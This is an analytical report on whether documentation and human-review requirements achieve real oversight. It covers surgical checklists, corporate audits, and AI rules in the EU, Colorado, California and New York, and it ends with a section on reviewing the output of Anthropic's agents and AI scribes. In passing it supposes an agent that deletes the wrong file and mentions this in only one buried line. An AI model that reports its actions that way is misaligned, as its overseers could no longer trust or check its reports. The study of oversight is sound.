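One likely reason for the uneven results is that hospital records overstate how well staff use the checklist. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with video and sound from the operating room. A nurse there ticks off each checklist item on a computer.

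| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the incision | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

The researchers counted an item as completed only if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time, so a nurse's silent check of a monitor did not count. Some of the missing checks may have been done. But the checklist is supposed to get the team talking, and a surgeon cannot learn from a silent check that the anaesthetist is worried about the patient's airway.

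The problem extends beyond one operating room in Copenhagen. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but when trained observers recorded 854 checks at ten hospitals, staff often fell short of full compliance (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% completion rate themselves, and often a nurse in the operating room decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Urbach and colleagues did not observe operations, and they accept that poor use of the checklist could explain their results. They also suggest that earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit.

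### Patients who read their notes

Patients were at the visit, so they can often tell whether the doctor's note is accurate. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three American health care organisations that let them read their notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered questions about errors, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. The mistakes that patients called very serious most often concerned diagnoses, medical history and medicines.

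The survey measured what patients believed were mistakes, and no doctor checked their answers. Only about 22% of the patients contacted replied, and those who had found something wrong were probably more likely to reply. In an earlier pilot at a Boston hospital, however, clinicians reviewed patients' reports of possible safety problems and judged well over half to be definite or possible concerns. Some reports led to a change in the record or in the patient's care.

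Readers other than the patient would struggle to find many of these errors. A colleague who reads that a patient has no family history of breast cancer has no reason to doubt it, but a patient whose mother had the disease will notice the mistake at once. Doctors also do little extra writing when patients can read their notes, because they have to write them anyway, though they may spend time answering patients' questions.

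### Audits of company accounts

Outside medicine, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a useful case because some companies had to comply while similar ones did not. The US Congress passed it after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. A common control is that the employee who approves a payment cannot also change the supplier's bank details. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them.

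Auditors find control weaknesses that companies miss. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed and found that auditors had detected about three quarters of them, usually by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate their weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did.

Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares do not need the auditor's opinion. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but lost $719 million in earnings because they failed to fix weaknesses in their controls. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to infer which companies had undisclosed problems.

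Iliev (2010) found that complying with section 404 reduced the market value of small companies on balance. Companies just above the $75 million cutoff reported their earnings more cautiously than those just below it, as Congress had hoped, but their audit fees roughly doubled. The study covered the first years of the rule, when companies had to set up and document many controls for the first time, so the cost may have fallen later.

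Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some small companies held back their growth to stay below the exemption cutoff.

Together, these studies suggest that the audits expose real problems but may not be worth the price at a small company. A company with 50 employees has to pay for many of the same tests as one with 500 and has less to lose if a control fails.

### What helpful requirements have in common

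Successful requirements were often sensibly designed and accompanied by good leadership and training, and no study here varied these factors one at a time. We can still see which explanations fit the cases.

**Adapting the check to the work** seems to help. Staff fitted the checklist to local practice in both the eight-hospital study and the Norwegian trial. Turley and Brindle (2026) argue in *Mining the Gap* that teams are less likely to accept or use a checklist that does not suit their needs. But adapting a checklist does not guarantee better results. In Ontario, results did not differ much between versions, although only nine hospitals had customised theirs. The Copenhagen hospital also adapted its checklist, which had 28 items instead of WHO's 19.

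How a hospital introduces a checklist may matter more than the wording. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) attributed poor use of the checklist at a children's hospital to how the hospital had introduced and spread it. Senior staff also have to take part. Turley and Brindle discuss a study of 212 vascular procedures in Belgium, in which more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist. A junior nurse may find it hard to insist that a surgeon stop and listen.

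**A reader who can tell good work from bad** also matters. Ontario published every hospital's compliance rate, but readers saw only a percentage, so a hospital could satisfy them by ticking boxes. By contrast, a patient can compare a note with the visit, and a company's auditor can pick out a few payments and trace who approved them. If managers only count how many AI outputs their staff have marked as reviewed, staff can satisfy them by ticking boxes too.

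Timing matters because some mistakes can be fixed only if they are caught early. If a nurse notices before the incision that the patient has not had an antibiotic, the anaesthetist can give it straight away. The residents in McDonald and colleagues' trial received computer reminders while they could still order the missing test. A Medicare auditor who reads a note a year after the visit can ask for money back but cannot check how the patient's throat looked at the visit. Asking hiring managers to record a judgment before they see an AI's score would likewise put the check before the decision.

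Late checks can still improve later work. An auditor who finds a weak payment control in December may prevent a fraud in March, but only if somebody repairs the control. Estimates by Ge, Koester and McVay suggest that companies often fail to make such repairs when no outside auditor is checking.

An early check can also make the rest of the job easier. In the Copenhagen operations, the pause before the incision typically took less than a minute. If the surgeon uses it to warn of heavy bleeding, the nurses can have blood ready. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the required check and the unrecorded work are then complements. The benefit is smaller if the surgeon reads out 28 items while the nurses open instruments.

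### Removing useless requirements

Even a well-designed set of checks tends to grow, and few organisations have a routine for shrinking it. Hawaii Pacific Health, which runs four hospitals, started one in 2017 called "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff". It asked staff to nominate anything in the electronic record that they thought was badly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". Melinda Ashton, a doctor and executive there, described the programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018.

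Nurses, for example, had to make an hourly note that they had checked on each patient. Each entry took about 24 seconds, and removing the requirement saved an estimated 1,700 nursing hours a month across the four hospitals. An emergency doctor asked why staff had to print a summary of each visit, get the patient to sign it and scan it back into the record. Nobody could give a good reason, so the hospitals dropped the step.

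The nurses could still look in on patients without recording it. Ashton's figures cover the time saved but do not show whether nurses visited as often as before or whether patients fared any differently.

Some of the nominated documentation was necessary but clumsy, so the hospitals looked for a quicker way to do it instead of deleting it. In other cases, staff had not understood why they needed to record something or how to use the tools, so the hospitals explained.

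Industrial companies have a similar problem. Safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and two colleagues (2018) coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Some of it is duplication, as when a building contractor and its client each require a form about the same ladder. Clutter also builds up when companies apply rules for dangerous sites to offices, or write procedures in far more detail than the task needs.

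Clutter builds up because adding a requirement is easier than removing one. A manager who introduces a form after an accident looks responsible, but one who abolishes a form may be blamed for the next accident, even if the form would not have prevented it. Rae and Provan (2019) also point out that companies do some safety work mainly to show regulators and clients that they are safe. If a law or contract requires this work, a company cannot drop it on its own, even when the work does little to protect anyone.

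This explanation is persuasive, but it rests mainly on argument and examples. It does not show how much of a typical company's safety paperwork is useless, or whether companies become safer when they cut it.

Staff are in a good position to notice when a requirement is useless, but they can also resent requirements that help. In a survey of staff at the hospitals that first tested the surgical checklist, about a fifth said it took a long time to complete. But when asked whether they would want it used if they were having an operation themselves, 93% said yes. A similar question could help an organisation decide which checks to keep.

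## What do AI rules require people to do, and how have earlier duties been carried out?

AI laws place duties on organisations, but specific people have to carry them out. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, the supplier's engineers have to build the logging system and the company's IT staff have to store the logs. A recruiter has to look at more than the ranking, and somebody else may have to reconsider a rejected application. The laws differ most in how much evidence of this review the recruiter has to leave.

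### Logs and overseers in Europe

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses whether someone can repay a loan, or forms part of a medical device.

Article 12 requires developers to build these systems so that they record events automatically. The records should help people notice risks and monitor how the systems are working. Under Article 19, developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems in their own work. The Act is specific about the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. That log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

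Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is largely about design. Developers must make it possible for a person to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The person should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

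The Act does not say how long a check should take, and these articles do not require overseers to record why they agreed with the system. Two people must normally confirm a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In other uses, such as hiring, a European recruiter who thinks hard about a ranking could leave the same log as one who glances at it, unless the developer has chosen to record what each of them opened and for how long.

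The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some time, no one will be able to study how European overseers carry them out.

### When a Colorado manager has seen the score

Colorado's law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. Most of its duties apply only if an AI output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

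Tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a person to review are exempt, even though a summary can influence a manager, for example by leaving out the job that best qualifies a candidate. But in its August proposal, the Colorado Department of Law treated any opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a summary that called someone a weak communicator would probably have lost the exemption.

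Nobody can observe directly how much a score influenced a manager, so the rules the attorney general adopted in November presume influence if the employer reviewed the score before or during the decision. The rules, as quoted by Staney, list the evidence that can rebut this presumption: an independent review of substantial other information, enough time for that review, authority, expertise, and a decision that departed from the AI's output. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

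The August proposal had a narrower presumption, which applied only if the decision also agreed with the AI's output, so it did not cover a manager who rejected the AI's top-ranked candidate. Crenshaw criticised this condition on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in October, and the adopted wording that Staney quotes does not include it.

The Chamber probably didn't want this result. Dropping the condition widens the presumption to include managers who turned down the AI's top choice. They now have to use that decision as evidence of independence. Crenshaw had asked the department to replace the condition with a test of the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independence. Under the adopted text, employers still have to raise those points in rebuttal.

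Time is a new item on the list. The August version of the standard that Colorado chose covered whether the manager had other information, authority and subject knowledge, but not whether the manager had time to use them. The item about departing from the AI's output comes from the standard that the department rejected.

An employer that rebuts the presumption by showing that the score did not materially influence a decision does not owe the candidate an explanation of the tool's role or a human review. The evidence therefore has financial value to the employer, although no one pays a fee for it.

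The August draft of the rules gives the example of an employer that chooses 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a recruiter looks at every application and spends three minutes on each one recording what they read and why they decided as they did, the writing adds a little over four hours. The employer could instead accept that the law covers the tool, send notices to the 77 unsuccessful applicants and review the cases of those who ask. If four people ask and each review takes an hour, the reviews take about as long as the writing would have. Reviewing on request focuses the recruiter's effort on disputed decisions rather than spreading it over all 87, many of which nobody would dispute, but it helps only applicants who know they can complain.

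Either approach would be new to most recruiters. Employers measured how fast recruiters worked, and Staney, who has worked in the industry for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate.

### Colorado's evidence and the old billing items

The table sets Colorado's evidence beside the nearest items in the old E/M rules for American doctors.

| Evidence in Colorado | Nearest item in the E/M rules | Main difference |
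|---|---|---|
| Independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output | Questions about symptoms, examination findings and data reviewed | The E/M rules counted items, while Colorado sets no number |
| Time reasonably necessary for the review | Time, for visits that were mostly counselling | Time could set the doctor's fee, while in Colorado it helps to show that a review was real |
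| Authority to conduct the review | None | One company policy could support many decisions |
| Expertise in the subject | None | Training records or a CV could support many decisions |
| A decision that departed from the AI's output | None | The decision itself is the evidence |

A doctor could work out which extra line in a note would raise the fee for a visit, such as "no weight loss" for a cough. A Colorado manager can't identify such a line because the rules don't say how much information is "substantial". This makes it harder to meet the standard with a stock phrase, but also harder to know how much to write.

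The two systems are most alike in requiring people to show evidence of work they have already done. Medicare's auditors assumed that a doctor had done only what the note recorded. Colorado likewise gives a hiring manager no credit for interviews and reading without evidence of them.

An employer can document a manager's authority and expertise once, when it appoints the manager. But this shows only that the manager was able to make an independent decision, not that the manager made one. The most direct evidence about a particular decision is the review itself and the time it took, and someone has to produce that evidence again for every candidate.

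### Reconsidering a rejection

If the tool is covered, a rejected candidate can ask for a second person to review the decision. According to Staney, the adopted deadlines give the employer 30 days to explain the tool's role, 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review. AI may not assist in the review, so the reviewer cannot ask a chatbot to summarise the file.

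The statute requires a trained reviewer with the power to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as the application itself, and must not default to the system's output. The employer must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced the output.

The August draft added that, where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or one of that person's subordinates, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from steering by senior managers. It is difficult to see who could do this job at a firm with one recruiter and one owner.

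The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives two examples of reviews that might require different amounts of thinking. In one, software predicts that a tenant will not pay the rent, and the landlord declines to renew the lease. The tenant points out that investigations had cleared them of some of the violations on their record. The software never had that information, so running it again would not help, and the reviewer has to weigh the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop's software turns down a customer for a store credit card. The reviewer only checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the shop's minimum.

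The second review is closer to checking a calculation than to making a judgment. That is reasonable if the limit makes sense, but the reviewer does not have to ask whether it does. A company that relies on fixed limits could therefore do many of its reviews quickly and without much expertise.

The draft also listed what the company would have to record about each review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the reviewer's access to information about the tool, the result and a written justification. Software or the personnel department could supply most of this. Only the justification would take the reviewer much effort, and only it could show how the reviewer reasoned. The candidate would also receive specific reasons, which could not just repeat the software's general logic.

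The draft stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful", but gave no equivalent sign of a meaningful review that upheld a decision. A company that wanted its reviews to look serious would therefore have had a reason to reverse a few decisions, whether or not they were wrong.

Candidates have a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, whether a review was reasonable depended on factors such as the harm to the person, the cost of the review, the company's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. The company had to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing.

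### Is Colorado's law in force?

Colorado's governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the requirements the legislature removed, including risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Lawyers and compliance staff would have done most of that work. The remaining duties concern individual decisions, so more of the work is likely to fall to the people who make those decisions.

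The rules are not yet final, and enforcement is on hold because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed to the hold on 27 April, before the legislature passed the new act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also describes the suit as a challenge to the earlier law. According to Staney, the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, so it could end before or after the duties begin.

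Even without the hold, enforcement would be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix any fixable violation before the state sues, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act gives rejected candidates no new right to sue, but they can still bring discrimination claims under existing law.

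### Too much work or too little protection?

Businesses objected most strongly to the timetable. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind anyone later. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries raised the timetable again at the October hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

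AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, said that a lender would have to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to the original evidence, and set up a way to track and document their work. It feared that its members might have two months or less to do this once the requirements were settled. The attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the duties were due to begin. The concern therefore seems justified, although the hold on enforcement and the 60-day repair period make a late start less risky.

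Crenshaw also objected that the draft rules on human review went beyond the statute, and that companies would have to name every source of a person's data, including their suppliers' sources. The law firm Seyfarth thought the August draft might require much more compliance work than the statute alone. Some of the extra detail has a purpose, however. "Does not default to the system output" is a sensible aim, but a new reviewer would not know from it what to do.

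By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked Colorado for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing. New York City's experience with a weaker law, described below, gives some support to their position.

### The same manager in California

California's rules on automated decisions apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover a tool whose output a manager conscientiously reviews. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with Colorado, where a tool that only guides or assists a decision can also be covered.

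If a manager in California and one in Colorado both meet California's three-part test of knowledge, analysis and authority, the California manager's involvement takes the tool outside that state's rules, while the Colorado manager's employer has to rebut a presumption that the tool's score mattered. Both employers have a reason to keep evidence of the manager's work.

California's rules are also less likely than Colorado's to cover small organisations. They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no such limits and applies to non-profit organisations too.

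Where California's rules apply, a business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn it. Some hiring tools are exempt, provided that the employer uses them only to assess whether candidates can do the job and the tools work without unlawful discrimination.

### Duties for AI developers

Colorado also requires the companies that build the tools to describe the intended uses, the categories of training data and the known limitations, and to provide instructions for monitoring and human review. They must tell customers about material updates and keep records, including version numbers and lists of changes, for at least three years. Engineers and product managers do most of this work. A recruiter who wants to know whether a tool is unreliable for people with career breaks depends on the developer having tested this and recorded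 the result.

Laws on the most powerful AI models focus more on the developer's own safety work. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the federal government in the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

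These duties resemble those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which auditors test a company's financial controls. Safety researchers and engineers will probably have to document their controls before anybody can test them, as accountants did under that law. But financial auditors had decades of practice in tracing payments, and there is much less agreement about how to test whether a company would notice dangerous behaviour in an AI model.

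### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has had an audit law for AI hiring tools since 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group. This is the share of the group's candidates that the tool selected, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign. The city's law does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using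 the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how employers had responded. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the documents that a job applicant should be able to find. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice about their tools.

The researchers could not tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city interpreted this to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test, and they do not have to publish a decision that it doesn't. An employer with no posted audit may have no AI tool, may have a tool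 that falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools in use.

The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators failed to route three quarters of them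 correctly.

The 17 cases are only potential ones because the comptroller's staff, like the students, struggled to judge whether a tool was covered. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department was not checking thoroughly. Candidates also had trouble complaining, because those who never received a notice might not have known that the employer used a tool.

Colorado's presumption addresses part of this problem. A New York employer could stay outside the law by privately deciding that its recruiters gave more weight to something other than the score, while a Colorado employer whose recruiters saw the score needs evidence for that claim. But the presumption has little effect until somebody asks for the evidence, and only the attorney general's office can bring a case in Colorado. If that office relies on complaints, as New York's department did, a missing record could go unnoticed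 for years.

### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Even when a law clearly requires a person to review a decision, that person may just sign off on it. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's March 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* describes how one insurer carried out these reviews.

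Cigna's PXDX system compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for rejection, and a company doctor signed off the rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to submit 50. Internal documents showed that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

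At that rate, all 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours. A company planning for real reviews would have had to employ many more doctors or reject fewer claims.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple code matching, not AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost tests. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received the service, so a rejection did not deny anyone care. But a patient could still be left with the bill.

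Cigna's defence is partly reasonable, because a doctor may have nothing to add when a test is plainly not covered for a particular diagnosis. But the legal duty was based on the assumption that a doctor's knowledge might matter, for instance if the patient had a second condition that justified the test. A doctor who did not open the file could not have noticed it. The signature indicated to patients and regulators that a doctor had made the decision, when in practice it came from the list of codes.

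The case also shows why Colorado was right to add time to its list of evidence. An insurer would find it very hard to argue that 1.2 seconds was enough for an independent review of substantial information, and ordinary software logs can capture review times automatically. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who opens a file, takes a phone call and then clicks "confirm" looks more careful in the logs than an experienced colleague who reads quickly and gets it right.

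## What is left for people when AI does the work and writes the paperwork?

Cigna's doctors could have read more of the claims they rejected if the company had given them more time. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, many employees could not read everything their AI produces even if they did nothing else all week. They work with agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, and come back to a person with results or questions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's staff, found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

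### Reading a week's output

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read what their agents write in a week. They counted each token (the fragments of words in which a language model writes) as three quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the hours for four groups of staff. The other two columns are calculated from these hours.

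| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Words | Share a person could read in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 2.4% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read it all even without sleeping.

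Reading a random 2.4% will probably catch a common fault but is likely to miss a rare one. If the same mistake appears in 100 scattered places, the reader has about a 91% chance of seeing it at least once. If an agent deleted the wrong file and mentioned it in only one line, the reader has a 2.4% chance of seeing that line.

Nobody needs to read everything. Managers do not read every draft their staff throw away, and automated tests can check much of an engineer's code. But people comfortably read ordinary prose at 250 words a minute, and a lawyer checking a contract reads more slowly.

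The study has some evidence that unread code does no obvious damage. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean account of the study's methods, the researchers compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same engineer added to the same folder in the same month. Engineers later deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because people delete code when they notice something wrong with it, so code they read less closely could do just as well on this measure.

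### Managing agents

Employees cope with the volume partly by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic calls this meta-work. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing the work of other agents, building dashboards and monitors, and documenting how the work is done. Hochstein mentions employees who set one agent to review another's output, and an agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention.

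A monitor can make the reading manageable. If it flags 1% of an engineer's 6.4 million words, the engineer has about four hours of reading left. But the engineer will then see only the kinds of trouble the monitor can detect, so somebody also has to read a sample of what it did not flag.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in about a year. In the infrastructure group it was 29%. The researchers used an automatic classifier to label 2,000 one-line chat summaries as meta-work or not. The 22% is therefore a share of sessions, which can last anywhere from two minutes to a whole afternoon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports it as 22% of employees' time, which the study did not measure.

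*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked its staff in April 2026 how AI had changed their daily work, a fifth of the answers described a shift "from actually doing work to managing Claudes".

Agents are often poor at showing which of their requests matter. One engineer compared them to children who raise the alarm as loudly for an unopened juice box as for a bleeding finger. A person with 20 requests has to open each one to find out which is serious, and this takes attention away from the serious one.

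The study also found that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. This is weak evidence of a heavy burden on people, because users may be doing something more important while the agent waits. If an agent works for two minutes and its user returns ten minutes after starting it, the agent has been idle for 80% of the time. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

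Anthropic's staff also face pressure to record their work, and this pressure does not come from any law. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the study's description of private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". The likely reason is that if two engineers settle a question over lunch, their agents will carry on as if it were still open until somebody writes the answer down. An oversight requirement would add to this pressure, though a company that already records most of its decisions would have less new writing to do.

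People still talk to each other. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and the increase is 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth.

One company's data can show that such a workplace is possible, but not that it is typical. Anthropic sells the product in question, and Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study because the company was expected to list its shares soon. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results, because Anthropic published only totals and charts. The company also tripled in size in a year, which would change how people work even without AI. These problems affect the reading-time estimate least, since it is little more than a word count. But few other employers let their staff run as many agents, so 424 hours is probably near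 the top of the range.

### Checking at other companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* followed in November 2026, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells several that concern checking.

One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents. Managers hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring for the job by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers considered offering gift cards to speed people up.

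The account doesn't show which reviewers are right. Slow reviewers may be reading the document carefully or just working slowly, while fast ones may have learned where mistakes usually occur or may be approving without reading. A gift card for speed would reward both kinds of fast reviewer equally. This is the kind of bonus Holmstrom and Milgrom warned against, because the company can time a review much more easily than it can judge its quality.

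Elsewhere, AI had shifted the checking to people who never asked for it. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that an enthusiastic user sends to the IT team. The recipients have to work out the meaning of text that the sender spent only seconds on. A chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast relied on out-of-date assumptions. This kind of verification is unlikely to appear in a job description or timesheet.

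AI also reads records of people's work. Some supervisors start the day with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and error rate, and can ask about a dip in a particular hour. An engineering executive said that people used to make sure their boss understood what they were doing, and now have to make sure the boss's AI agent understands it too. Garfinkel and Bittner argued that clinic staff wrote records for the readers they expected. If other workers do the same, some will start to write for the software.

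These are anecdotes from companies that had chosen to buy Claude, and interviewees probably remembered unusual cases best. They do show that the time a tool saves doesn't always go into better checking. Among the uses of AI whose benefits interviewees specified, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest. These percentages count uses rather than hours, so one large use could outweigh many small ones.

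### When AI takes the notes

All of this adds to what people must read, but AI can also take over what they must write. If it does, a forecast that oversight requirements will overwhelm people with documentation could be badly wrong. One example from the company interviews is a project manager at a construction firm who used to phone every site each morning, collect progress reports and write a daily summary for the client. An agent now does this, and the manager has more time to discuss the project with the client.

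Medicine provides a stronger test. An ambient scribe is AI that transcribes a medical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to sign. A language model turns the transcript into the note, with the history, findings and plan in their usual places. In the visit about the three-week cough, the doctor would talk to the patient, say aloud that the lungs sound clear, and find a draft on the screen a minute or so later.

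Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested whether AI scribes save doctors time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors given Nabla's scribe cut their time on notes by about 9.5% compared with the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot had no significant reduction. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more time.

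Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, at UW Health in Wisconsin. They gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in randomly ordered stages over 24 weeks. Clinicians spent roughly half an hour less on documentation each day, and their burnout score improved by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

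Doctors in Los Angeles also reported somewhat less burnout. Participants in both trials knew whether they had the scribe, which could have affected their answers about how they felt, but is less likely to have affected the logged time. Geisinger's shorter templates had saved almost no writing time, probably because they mostly removed text that nobody typed, whereas a scribe drafts text the doctor would otherwise have to write.

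The objection is therefore partly right. AI can reduce the work of documentation, though the amount varies a good deal between products and workplaces. A recording duty still creates work for the clinician when AI writes the record, because the clinician has to read the draft and sign it.

### Who catches the mistakes?

An AI scribe can record things that did not happen. When the Permanente Medical Group in California introduced one to thousands of doctors, Tierney and colleagues (2024) found that its drafts were mostly accurate, with some exceptions. One doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft recorded it as already performed. Another talked about problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the draft listed a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

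*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) measured errors in AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences against transcripts of the consultations and found that 1.47% contained something invented. They judged 44% of those inventions to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.45% of the relevant material.

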